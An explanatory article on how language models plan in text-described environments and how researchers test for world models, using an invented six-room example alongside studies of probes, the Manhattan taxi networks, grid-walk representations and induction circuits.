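# How language models plan in environments described only in the prompt

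## What it means to plan in a world given only in the prompt

A language model is a computer program that continues a given text, called the prompt. Planning means choosing actions in advance to bring about a wanted result. A model may need to plan when the prompt describes a setting, such as a map, a game or a computer system, and sets a task there. If the setting is new, the model cannot have learned its layout or rules in training, so it has to get them from the prompt or from what happens when it acts.

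### States, actions and plans

In planning research, an environment is a world with states, actions that change the state, and a goal. A state is one complete situation of that world. LaValle (2020), in *2.1.1 Problem Formulation*, advises including everything relevant to the task and nothing else, so a problem about moving a robot in France should ignore the light bulbs in China. The transition rule determines which state follows when an action is taken in the current state. LaValle writes it as x′ = f(x, u), where x is the current state, u the action and x′ the new state. The goal is a set of states, any of which counts as success, and a plan is a finite sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one of them. Some actions are available only in some states, and a plan that calls for an unavailable action fails at that step.

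A small invented world makes this concrete. It has six rooms. Open passages join Dax and Wug, Wug and Fep, Dax and Lorp, and Lorp and Tiv, and people can walk them in both directions. A locked door joins Fep and Zin, and its key lies in Lorp. The traveler starts in Dax and wants to reach Zin. The shortest plan takes seven actions:

| Step | Action | Room afterwards | Key | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
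| 0 | (start) | Dax | in Lorp | locked |
| 1 | go to Lorp | Lorp | in Lorp | locked |
| 2 | take the key | Lorp | carried | locked |
| 3 | return to Dax | Dax | carried | locked |
| 4 | go to Wug | Wug | carried | locked |
| 5 | go to Fep | Fep | carried | locked |
| 6 | unlock the door | Fep | carried | unlocked |
| 7 | enter Zin | Zin | carried | unlocked |

No shorter plan exists, because taking the key, unlocking the door and entering Zin require one action each, Lorp is one move from Dax, and Fep is three moves from Lorp.

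The rooms lie in a single line, in the order Tiv, Lorp, Dax, Wug, Fep, Zin. The right first move leads away from the goal, toward the key. A traveler who heads straight for the door reaches Fep in two moves but can't unlock it. The traveler can still go back for the key, which brings the total to eleven actions. In a world with irreversible actions, a false start like this could make the goal unreachable.

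The state should include the traveler's room, whether the traveler has the key, and whether the door is locked. The room alone is not enough to choose the best move, because the traveler is in Dax at both step 0 and step 3, but the best move is Lorp at step 0 and Wug at step 3. The three facts in the state give 24 combinations (six rooms, key carried or not, door locked or not). Only 16 can occur, because the traveler cannot unlock the door without the key or enter Zin until the door is unlocked.

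This is the simplest kind of planning because nothing changes unless the traveler acts, each action has only one possible result, and the traveler always knows the full state. Working computer systems routinely break all three conditions.

A world model is a representation of an environment, either inside the network or written down, that can be used to make predictions about states and actions not yet tried. A correct plan is weak evidence that a language model has a world model, and researchers disagree about what would be stronger evidence.

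### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in context

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network predicts its training text well. Knowledge in weights is what the model retains from training, and it is available in every conversation. Knowledge in context comes from the prompt or from what the model observes while acting.

A model can store a city's street map in its weights. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined a network trained only on random routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. They could decode 99.6% of the intersections from its internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. Vafa and colleagues, who introduced this kind of network in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), had judged its map more harshly, because its routes implied an impossible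 street layout and forced detours caused it to make mistakes. Beckmann and colleagues trace those errors to faults in tracking the taxi's position rather than to the map, which they find accurate.

General-purpose models hold far less about any one town. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 82 street-level questions about West Lafayette, Indiana: the coordinates of a gym, the cycling distance between two buildings, the nearest supermarkets. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered 3.1% of them correctly from its weights. Extra reasoning made no material difference, unsurprisingly, since reasoning can't recover an address that training never stored. With access to a map database and its tools, the same model scored 99.3%. The tools also did the geometry and route-finding, so the gap reflects what the weights lack more than how well the model reads a map.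 In a small side test, models generally made fewer errors about New York and Chicago than about West Lafayette and Indianapolis, as one would expect if they best learn the places that people write about most.

When a language model gives directions from what it learned in training, they can be fluent but wrong. Moratz, Daute and colleagues (2025), in *Bilateral Spatial Reasoning about Street Networks*, asked ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, for the way from the main station in Münster to a nearby street. It directed the walker onto a street that does not exist in Münster, and then toward the city center, away from the destination. The alternative is to put the map in the prompt, as Truong, Lau and Qi (2025) did with real road networks in *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*. Their models filled gaps in recorded GPS tracks with valid paths, without using navigation software.

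Most real tasks draw on both kinds of knowledge. In *Can MLLMs Find Their Way in a City?* (2025), models navigate routes of about two kilometers in New York, São Paulo, Tokyo and Vienna. The streets they see along the way are part of the context, but the prompt also has them write out walking directions to the destination, which draws on whatever they learned about the city in training. The six-room example also mixes the two. "Dax" and "Wug" mean nothing, but the description never explains what a key does, so the model has to rely on training for that. A stricter test would also replace words like "key".

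Problems arise when the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gave 31 small and medium-sized models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models relied more on memory, but changing the wording of the question could shift the result by tens of percentage points. Commercial models follow the prompt more often. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 adopted a contradicting statement 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.1% of the time. The rates fell to 84.0% and 85.1% when the models had first committed to their own answer. Similarly, an agent working in a system that closely resembles a famous one, but with one setting changed, may rely on its memory of the famous system instead of the prompt.

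Experimenters who want to measure learning from context alone invent their material. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the CL-bench benchmark from fictional legal systems, new game rules, modified manuals and obscure technical documents. Without this material, the model they tested solved under 1% of the tasks, so nearly all success on CL-bench has to come from the prompt.

### Stated rules, sample paths and discovery

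A new world can reach a model in three ways, and they make quite different demands.

The prompt can state the rules, as the description of the six rooms does. The model then has all the facts and must deduce a plan from them by assembling the map, noticing the lock and ordering the steps. Even this is hard when the rules are long. The ten models that Dou and colleagues tested on CL-bench solved 17.2% of its tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) cites 28.1% for the same model when an added method drafts a specification from the context and checks the answer against it. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 several times. The scoring is also strict. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a task counts as solved only if the response passes every item on its checklist, and the checklists average about 17 items.

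How the prompt presents the facts also matters. Yamada, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models*, described small grids of objects to GPT-4 either as a complete map listed row by row or one step at a time along a walk. GPT-4 did slightly worse with the complete map, even though it contained more information.

A prompt can also show sample paths without stating the rules. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, assign fruit names to the cells of a grid and print a random walk of 48 to 80 steps as a bare list of fruits. A few example pairs convey the task, which is to name the fruit two cells to the right of a given one. They use the term "in-context world modeling" for the general problem of inferring a world from observations and then performing a different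 task in it.

For the six rooms, a sample path might read Dax, Lorp, Tiv, Lorp, Dax, Wug, Fep, Wug. This path shows every open passage but nothing about Zin. A longer path that picked up the key and went through the door would show that the sequence works, but not whether the key mattered or the door simply opens on the first visit to Fep after a trip to Lorp. Because this kind of evidence fits more than one rule, the model has to generalize. CL-bench has a category for this kind of task, in which the prompt contains experimental data or a simulated system instead of stated rules. The average solving rate in that category was only 11.8%.

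In the remaining case the model must discover the world by acting. Its observations show only the part of the state visible from where it stands, so its actions have to gather information as well as make progress. In Dax the traveler sees two exits and has no reason to prefer either. If the traveler chooses Wug first, the run takes at least nine actions, or eleven if the traveler goes on to Fep before turning back, however well the traveler plans afterwards. The length of a first run therefore depends on luck and exploration as well as planning skill.

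*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) tested models on questions about the layout of furnished rooms, either after they read a ready-made record of someone else's exploration or after they explored for themselves. In the version with rendered images, GPT-5.2's score fell from 57.1% to 46.0% when it had to explore, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60.5% to 57.3%. Simple scripted explorers covered the rooms in about nine steps, while the models took fourteen or more and ended up with no better picture of the rooms. Part of the difficulty, then, is deciding where to look. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions, models must also work out the goal.

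### How a model produces a plan

Language models read and write tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in all the text so far and produces one token. After "The capital of Hungary is", the next token is likely to be "Budapest". The program adds that token to the text and runs the network again, so the model writes a plan one token at a time.

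Suppose the model must respond to the six-room prompt with only the next action. Its first token after "go to" commits it to Lorp or Wug. To choose Lorp for the right reason, the network must work out within a forward pass that the way to Zin is locked and that the key is in the other direction. This is latent planning, which means working out later steps inside the network without writing them down.

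Alternatively, the model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. It might write that the door is locked, that the key is in Lorp, and that Lorp must therefore come first. Each sentence becomes input to every later forward pass, so the text serves as working memory and the network doesn't have to solve the whole problem at once.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Many current products let the user set how much reasoning the model writes. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), for example, lists GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 twice each, once with reasoning set to "high" and once with it set to "none". Results at one setting do little to predict results at the other, so a planning score means little unless the reasoning setting is reported with it.

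To act, a model also needs a harness, the software that gives it observations, carries out its actions and controls what earlier text stays in the prompt. In the experiments of *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a model acts in a simulated household described in text. At each step the harness shows it the five most recent pairs of observation and action, and reads its next action from a marked spot in the reply. With this limit, an agent in the six rooms might see the key in Lorp, leave it there, walk to Fep and try the locked door three times. By then its prompt would no longer include the observation of the key.

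An agent's results therefore depend on both the model and the harness. *Context Language Models* (2026) compares different harnesses with the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, on ten long software tasks. Progress stopped within two hours with the basic harness, but continued for the full twelve hours with three others that managed the contents of the prompt.

### Codebases, company systems and websites

The same vocabulary applies to the environments where people now use agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) treats a computer terminal as an environment in which the actions are typed commands and the observations are the printed output. The state includes every file and running process, most of which the agent doesn't see. A software release that fails until someone has updated the database poses the same problem as the door between Fep and Zin, and an agent that tries the release command first will get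 stuck in the same way.

Training cannot cover all of these environments. A company's internal tools, naming habits and permissions, for example, are mostly absent from public text. Matsutani and colleagues note that a coding agent may have to infer how an unfamiliar codebase is organized and what its functions do from the surrounding code and the results of running it. For the same reason, they test web agents on sites that differ from those in the examples. Agents frequently fail to reuse what earlier tasks revealed, according to *Continual Learning Bench*, which gives them series of tasks with a shared hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase.

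When an environment is described only in the prompt, an agent's usefulness depends on how good a model of the environment it can build from that description and how far ahead it can plan with that model. The damage it could do if it pursued the wrong goal depends on the same two abilities.

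## What would show that a model has built a world model

Suppose a language model reads the description of the six rooms and writes the correct seven actions. It may have built a map and searched it, or it may have adapted one of the many stories in its training data in which somebody fetches a key before opening a door. We can't tell which from the plan alone, and the further evidence worth collecting depends on what we mean by a world model.

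### Definitions in use

Researchers have no universally accepted definition of "world model", according to the survey *World Models* (2026). In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the term usually means a learned transition rule plus a predictor of reward, which let the program try out plans without carrying them out. Others now apply the term to video generators that don't represent actions. A second survey, *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), grades systems by whether they support local prediction, simulation good enough to base decisions on, or revision in light of new evidence.

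In *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) describes being a model as a matter of degree, which depends on which questions people can answer with the thing and how much work they must do outside it. A printed map of the solar system shows how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury, but not where either will be in three weeks. An orrery, a mechanical solar system with a crank, can show both. Working out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places requires a physics simulation, which is much more work to set up. Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* summarizes the same scale and puts at the bottom a static look-up table, which is a list of memorized answers to a fixed set of questions. Andreas places language models between the map and the orrery when they generate ordinary text, and somewhat higher when they have tools or can reason in writing.

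A table of moves seen in the six rooms would therefore rank very low. It might record a move from Dax to Lorp, but it has no entry for the distance from Tiv to Fep. A person could find that distance by chaining entries, but then the person would be doing the planning. There is no such person inside a network, and Mitchell points out that nobody understands well what fills the user's role there.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a more exact definition, which concerns the network's internals. They cut the network in two at some layer. The first half, f₁, turns the input into internal activity, and the second half, f₂, turns that activity into the output. The network contains a world model if some simple function g can recover facts about the world from the activity in the middle:

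g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here w is the true state of the world, α is the process that turns w into input, and φ(w) is a simplified description of w. For the six rooms, α(w) would be the text of the prompt, and φ(w) would be the traveler's room, the key and the door. Both g and φ have to be simple, because a complicated enough g could compute the facts itself.

The definition also includes conditions that exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can recover the same facts from the raw input, and "emergent" only if no such function can recover them from the output. It is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output, such as which room the network names next. In symbols, h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)), where z is the internal activity, f₂(z) is the resulting output, g(z) is the recovered facts, h picks out that aspect of the output, and φ₂ predicts it from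 the recovered facts alone.

Li and colleagues use tic-tac-toe to explain why perfect answers are not enough to show that a model has built a world model. A program could return the correct board by looking up every sequence of moves in a table, but they find it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Under their conditions, anything a probe found inside it would not count as learned, because a very simple function recovers the board from the raw input, where the odd-numbered moves are one player's squares and the even-numbered moves are the other's. It would not count as emergent either, because the program's output is the board itself.

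This definition covers only states. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to later work, so a network could meet every condition and still be unable to plan. They also expect general-purpose models to have at most "local" world models, which operate in some contexts but not others. A world model of an environment first described in the prompt would almost certainly be local.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It calls a representation flexibly deployable if it affects the model's responses in contexts other than the one that formed it, and inert in any context where a probe can read it but the model doesn't use it. Matsutani and colleagues adapted their fruit-grid task from this study. The model reads a random walk over words on a grid and must then apply a rule such as "two cells down".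 A model that stored only a table of the moves it saw would get partial credit if the rule were "one cell down", because the walk includes that move among others. It would fail at "two cells down", because the walk never makes that move in one step. Chaining two entries wouldn't solve the problem, since the entries don't record directions and the second step might go sideways.

The stricter demand is the relevant one for planning, because an agent typically learns about an environment during one task and has to use that knowledge in the next.

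### Changing the world and watching the plan

Behavioral tests change the task and observe the model's response without examining its internals. The experimenter can close a route or push the traveler off it (a detour), open a new route (a shortcut), move the goal, or change a rule. CogEval, a set of planning tests for language models, uses detours.

Suppose the prompt for the six rooms ends with a notice that the passage between Dax and Wug has closed and that a new passage joins Lorp and Fep. The best plan now takes five actions: go to Lorp, take the key, go to Fep, unlock the door and enter Zin. A model that returns to Dax after taking the key is still following the old route, and it gets stuck there. Other changes expose other weaknesses:

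| Change to the six rooms | Best plan from Dax | Result of repeating the old plan |
|---|---|---|
| Dax–Wug closes, Lorp–Fep opens | Lorp, take key, Fep, unlock, Zin (5 actions) | Fails at the fourth action |
| Lorp–Fep opens, nothing closes | The same 5 actions | Reaches Zin, two actions late |
| The goal moves to Tiv | Lorp, Tiv (2 actions) | Never enters Tiv |
| Unlocking no longer requires the key | Wug, Fep, unlock, Zin (4 actions) | Reaches Zin, three actions late |

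In the second and fourth rows, the old plan still works, so an experimenter who scores only success will miss the failure. In the fourth row, the prompt also conflicts with a strong habit from training of assuming that locked doors need keys. Moving the goal comes closest to what Lepori and colleagues require, because the model must use the same map in a new way.

A harder version of the test omits the notice that the passage is closed. The agent discovers this when it gets there and has to correct its own model of the rooms. *Agentic World Modeling* classes this kind of correction as its third grade.

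Mitchell describes a program that had learned to play the video game Breakout very well. When researchers moved the paddle up or down by a few pixels, its performance plummeted. The program had apparently learned patterns of pixels, not general concepts of a paddle or a ball.

Passing such a test does not show where the world model is, because a reasoning model can copy the list of passages into its chain of thought, strike one out, add another and search the updated list. That may be all an agent needs, but it does not show what the network can do without writing out its steps.

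### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a fact about the world from a network's internal activity. In the experiments that Andreas describes, small models from around 2019 read instructions for pouring and mixing colored liquids, and the probe predicted the final contents of each beaker correctly about 75% of the time. In text adventure games, it was right for 95% to 97% of objects.

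These scores are meaningful only in comparison with baselines, and for the beakers the margin over them was modest. Assuming that no beaker ever changes already gives 63%. Andreas's group also trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. That probe scored well above zero, though no better than methods that used no language model.

Even a large margin can mislead. The information may already be easy to read from the input. Li and colleagues note that counts of which words occur together contain a rough map of the world's geography, so finding such a map inside a language model does not show that the network built it. The network may also never use what the probe finds, since it could store the state of the world in one part of its activity and compute its answer entirely from another. And because that activity consists of thousands of numbers,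 some simple function of them will probably match some fact about the world by accident.

Interventions test whether a model uses an internal representation. Researchers change the activity that encodes it and check whether the output changes accordingly. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews and had a single neuron that tracked whether the review was favorable. Fixing the neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made it write positive text.

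Andreas's group did something similar with the beakers. One text ended with the first beaker empty and another with the second beaker empty. The researchers combined the internal representation of the first beaker from one text with that of the second beaker from the other, to represent a state that neither text described, in which both beakers were empty. The model's next instructions fitted this combined state much more often than they fitted either original state, which is far better evidence of a world model than the 75% figure.

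An intervention needs a control too, since almost any damage to a network makes its answers worse. In the fruit-grid task, Matsutani and colleagues delete the few directions in the model's activity that their probe reads, typically two out of several thousand, and compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. Networks can partly repair such losses, so the researchers retrain the probe and delete again, for twenty rounds. Only the harm beyond what the random deletions cause counts as evidence that the model used the map encoded in the probe's directions.

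Even a fact that passes this test may not be part of a coherent world model. Andreas's group altered one model's representation of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, so that the model described him as working for Apple. The representation of Google stayed the same, so the model would still name Pichai if asked who runs Google. Andreas compares this to tearing out a piece of a map and pasting it elsewhere.

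### The New York taxi experiment

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues made coherence measurable. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on probes and on counting how often a network's next move was legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* shows that a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Suppose Connect Four had seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, and play continued until the board was full. A program that picked columns at random, without any information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

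The remedy comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem. It applies to automata, which are systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. By this theorem, for any two states that really differ, some sequence of moves is allowed from one but not the other, though even the shortest such sequence may be long. In the original six rooms, a traveler in Dax can walk to Lorp or Wug whether or not she has the key, so the allowed next moves don't distinguish the two states. The shortest sequence open only to a traveler with the key is Wug, Fep, unlock.

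Vafa and colleagues derived two measures from this. Compression checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. For example, fetching the key and returning to Dax should leave the same options with or without a visit to Wug first. Distinction checks whether, after histories that lead to different states, the continuations the network allows differ where they should.

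"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" converted taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences of turns over a street map with 4,580 intersections and trained networks to predict the next turn. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. To test how the networks handled detours, the researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with a different legal one and let it continue.

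| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the location | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The first network did very well by the older standards, producing the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. But when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 50% chance it fell to zero. Probing the network had been successful but had not revealed this weakness.

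Vafa and colleagues rebuilt the map implied by 6,400 generated routes. Their method used real streets wherever it could and invented a street only when a route made no sense otherwise. The map for the random-walk network had streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the map rebuilt from those routes was much closer to Manhattan's.

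The word "collapse" fits only the networks trained on shortest routes. The random-walk network, which produced the strange map, still completed 97% of its routes when half of its turns were replaced at random. Its compression score also depends on the probability above which a turn counts as allowed. With a threshold of 1% the score is about 50%, but with 0.01% it is 79%, and distinction is still at 97%. These numbers fit well with Beckmann and colleagues' later finding that a network of this type has an accurate map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. Rebuilding a map from routes treats every error as an error in the map, including errors about where the taxi is.

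Training data had the same effect on networks trained on games of Othello. One trained on championship games scored 0% on compression, and one trained on randomly generated games scored 98%, although the two had scored about equally on the older tests. Tournament players avoid most of the positions that the rules allow, much as shortest routes leave out most of the wrong turns a driver could take. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) cites a related 2025 finding by Vafa's group that networks could predict accurately without capturing the underlying physics.

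All these networks learned their environments in training and stored them in their weights. The random-walk network trained on 91 million sequences from a single city, so its scores don't show whether a language model can build a world model from one description of six rooms. The two measures can still be applied to environments described in a prompt, because they require only a known environment and a model to question. Detours can be tested this way too, and the experimenter can also close a street in the prompt, whereas the taxi tests only moved the taxi.

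Vafa and colleagues began to test this by giving general-purpose language models seating puzzles. The prompt gives statements about where three people sit, and the state is the set of arrangements still possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the full arrangement. But when two different sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it judged further statements consistently in only 21% of cases. The best model on this measure, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 53%. These models are now several generations old. The scoring was also strict, since one disagreement among five sampled statements counted as failure. A model that judged each statement correctly 90% of the time, with random errors, would score only about 37%.

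### Other ways to get the right answer

A correct answer about a new world is evidence of a world model only if the experiment rules out simpler explanations, such as the model recalling a similar plan. Researchers can help rule out recall by changing the map after the model has read it, or by replacing familiar words with meaningless ones, which is known as the renaming test.

Another shortcut is to copy a transition that the prompt already contains. When the words in Lepori and colleagues' test lie along a line and the rule is to move one place, nearly every word has two neighbors, so naming either one at random is right slightly more than half the time. On grids, the same guess is right 31% to 33% of the time. In the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver must infer a rule for transforming colored grids, Matsutani and colleagues calculate that copying the input unchanged gets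 51% and 57% of the cells right, respectively.

Eliminating candidates is a shortcut that is easier to overlook. Lepori and colleagues use the rule "two cells down" on a grid of 16 words. Only the eight words in the top half can be questions, and only the eight in the bottom half can be answers, so the six examples in the prompt use twelve different words. The question uses a thirteenth. A model that avoids all thirteen has three words left, and a one in three chance of being right without knowing anything about the grid. The open-weight models scored about 40% in this setting. Nobody has shown that they did so by elimination, but 40% is much weaker evidence of a world model against a baseline of 33% than against the 6% expected from guessing among all 16 words.

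A model can also succeed by luck, and its chance of doing so depends on how many options are open. Matsutani and colleagues report that in Othello a random choice among the empty squares is a legal move 41% of the time. Longer answers are less likely to be right by chance. In the six rooms with Dax–Wug closed and Lorp–Fep open, a traveler who picks at random among the available actions has a 1 in 108 chance of completing the five-action plan. Getting the first action of that plan right is no evidence of a world model, because Dax now has only one exit.

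## Maps that form inside the network, and whether they are used

Suppose a story describes a chest containing only a key, then continues "You pick up the key". The chest is now empty, although the new sentence doesn't mention the chest. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether language models keep track of such consequences. A probe could often read the updated facts from the models' internal activity. These experiments produced the beaker and text-adventure results that Andreas later summarized.

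The probe recovered single facts much more reliably than whole scenes. The 75% figure counts each beaker separately, but the probe got every beaker in a scene right only 7.6% of the time for the BART model and 14.3% for T5. In the text adventures, it recovered the complete state in about half of cases. Planning depends on the complete state, as in the six rooms.

The ability came mostly from general training text. Networks trained only on the beaker instructions scored at most 62.8% per beaker, about the same as assuming that nothing ever changes.

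BART and T5 read a passage in both directions at once, so the representation of a beaker's first mention could include what happened to the beaker later. The probe was applied to that first mention. Most current language models read only from left to right, so the representation of a word depends only on the text before it, and the model has to carry updated facts forward to later mentions. More recent experiments examine those later mentions and use sample paths instead of descriptions.

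### The graph-tracing task

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, whose title abbreviates "in-context learning of representations", gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B a walk through an invented map. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers place 16 common, unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. Words that touch horizontally or vertically are neighbors.
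2. A program walks at random from neighbor to neighbor and writes down each word it visits. The model sees only this list.
3. The model predicts the next word. Its score is the total probability that it gives to neighbors of the current word. If the walk is at "car", whose neighbors are "apple" and "bird", a model that gives "apple" 50% and "bird" 30% scores 80%.
4. The researchers record the network's activity at a late layer whenever a word appears among the last 50, and average it for each word. This gives 16 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions.
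5. They apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points differ most, and plot the points along the top two.

Early in the walk, the plot shows no grid. After several hundred words, the 16 points form a slightly distorted 4-by-4 grid, with neighbors next to each other. The researchers also used rings, for which the prompt lists random pairs of neighbors. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as expected of two fruits. By layer 26, they were on opposite sides, as they were in the ring.

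Words that already have a familiar order are harder to rearrange. The days of the week, for example, already form a ring in the network's activity, in their usual order. When Park's group placed them around a ring in a new order, the usual order still occupied the two strongest directions in the activity, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the usual order at first and the new one after enough examples. An agent may likewise hold both arrangements at once when its prompt uses familiar names in an unfamiliar way.

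### Measuring the fit between map and activity

A plot can mislead, so the researchers also use a number, the Dirichlet energy. Let h_i be the average activity for word i, and let A_ij be 1 if words i and j are neighbors and 0 otherwise. The energy adds up the squared distances between neighbors:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

A low value means that neighbors on the map have similar representations. But E would also fall if all the representations shrank toward a single point, which would destroy the map. Normalized Dirichlet energy removes this problem by dividing by the same sum taken over all pairs of words:

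E_norm = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖² / Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²

For example, suppose four words, A, B, C and D, form a ring, and their representations lie in that order on the corners of a square with sides of length 1. Each of the four neighboring pairs has a squared distance of 1, for a total of 4. The two opposite pairs each have a squared distance of 2, so the total over all six pairs is 8, and the normalized energy is 4/8, or 0.5. Swapping the representations of B and C makes the pairs A–B and C–D diagonals, so the neighbors' total rises to 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6. The total over all pairs is still 8, so the normalized energy rises to 6/8, or 0.75.

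Randomly arranged representations average 0.67 on this ring because four of the six pairs are neighbors. On the 4-by-4 grid, only 24 of the 120 pairs are neighbors, so the random average is 0.20, and representations arranged in a perfect grid would score about 0.04. Scores are therefore comparable only between maps of the same shape.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues infer that the model first works out the structure and then uses it to make valid predictions. The order fits this account, but a map could also form early without affecting the model's answers.

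Park's group tested this by shifting the activity for the last word of the walk along the two plotted directions until it matched another word's position, then checking the model's prediction. On the grid, the model's top choice was a neighbor of the new position 57% of the time, against 17% with no shift and 16% with a random one. Using three directions raised the figure to 68%. They describe the test as preliminary and the causal link as incomplete. The shift may also have caused later layers to process the last word as a different word, in which case a model that only remembered what followed each word would give the same result.

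### Copying as a rival explanation

Park's group considered memorization too. A model that had seen a word before could simply repeat whatever came next to it. If each word in the prompt were an independent draw from n words, the chance that a given word had already appeared after l draws would be

p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

For a 25-word grid and 50 draws, that is 87%. Llama improved slowly at first and then quickly, which matched neither this curve nor one requiring two sightings. This counts against perfect copying after one or two sightings, but a model that copies unreliably until it has seen many examples would also improve slowly at first. A walk also lingers in one part of the grid, unlike independent draws.

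Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that copying explains both the accuracy and the map. Most language models are transformers, networks with attention heads that carry information from one position in the text to another. Two kinds of head can work together as an induction circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals, explains with the sequence ABCAB. A previous-token head marks each position with the item before it, so the position of C is marked with B. At the second B, an induction head finds the position marked with B and predicts the item there, C.

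Suppose a walk through the six rooms follows the path Dax, Lorp, Tiv, Lorp, Dax, Wug, Fep, Wug. At the last Wug, an induction circuit finds that Fep followed Wug earlier and predicts Fep. Its predictions are always valid because a walk only moves between neighboring rooms. The circuit would give no weight to Dax, although a passage joins it to Wug, because this path never went from Wug to Dax. A long walk crosses every passage in both directions, so the circuit would then give weight to every neighboring room.

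Arditi ranked the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they behaved in these two ways, then switched off the highest-ranked ones. Ransome (*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, 2026) ran similar tests on the same model and grid, and also erased the directions that held the map.

| Removed from the network | Score on the grid | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 90% | Arditi |
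| 32 random heads | about 85% | Arditi |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 60% | Arditi |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 40% | Arditi |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 30% | Arditi |
| Three random directions | 89.7% | Ransome |
| Three directions holding the map | 69.5% | Ransome |
| Top 32 copying heads | 28% | Ransome |
| Top 32 copying heads and the map | 20% | Ransome |

Guessing gives 18.8%, because a word on this grid has three neighbors on average out of 16 words.

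Removing the top induction heads cut accuracy by more than half but left the plotted grid intact, whereas removing the top previous-token heads broke up the grid and stopped further context from improving the predictions. Arditi's explanation is that previous-token heads blend each word's representation with that of the word before it, which in a walk is always a neighbor, so over many visits a word's representation averages out to a mixture of itself and its neighbors.

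To show that this is enough to draw a map, Arditi took 16 random vectors with no structure and added to each the average of its neighbors' vectors:

new e_i = e_i + average of e_j over the neighbors j of i

After this one step, principal component analysis showed a clear 4-by-4 grid.

The four-word ring shows why. Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost exactly perpendicular and equally long, so we can set their length to 1. Every pair then starts at a squared distance of 2, and the normalized energy is 8/12, or 0.67. After mixing, A becomes A + (B + D)/2, and B becomes B + (A + C)/2. The difference between them is (A − B − C + D)/2, which has a squared length of 1. A and C received the same addition, so their squared distance is still 2. These are the squared distances between the corners of a unit square, and the energy has dropped to 0.5. Mixing therefore produces a perfect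 map of the ring without any route planning or word prediction.

Arditi points out that this account doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only late in the text, even though previous-token heads work from the start. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) offers a fuller theory, in which averaging happens both along the text and from layer to layer. As the text grows, the representations of a word at different positions settle toward a common value, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the position. Each layer then averages a word with related words, so differences between close neighbors fade while the broad layout remains. The theory also explains why the energy falls without reaching zero. It assumes a particular attention pattern without explaining where it comes from, though that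 pattern accounts for over 70% of the attention connections that Yang and colleagues measured in real models.

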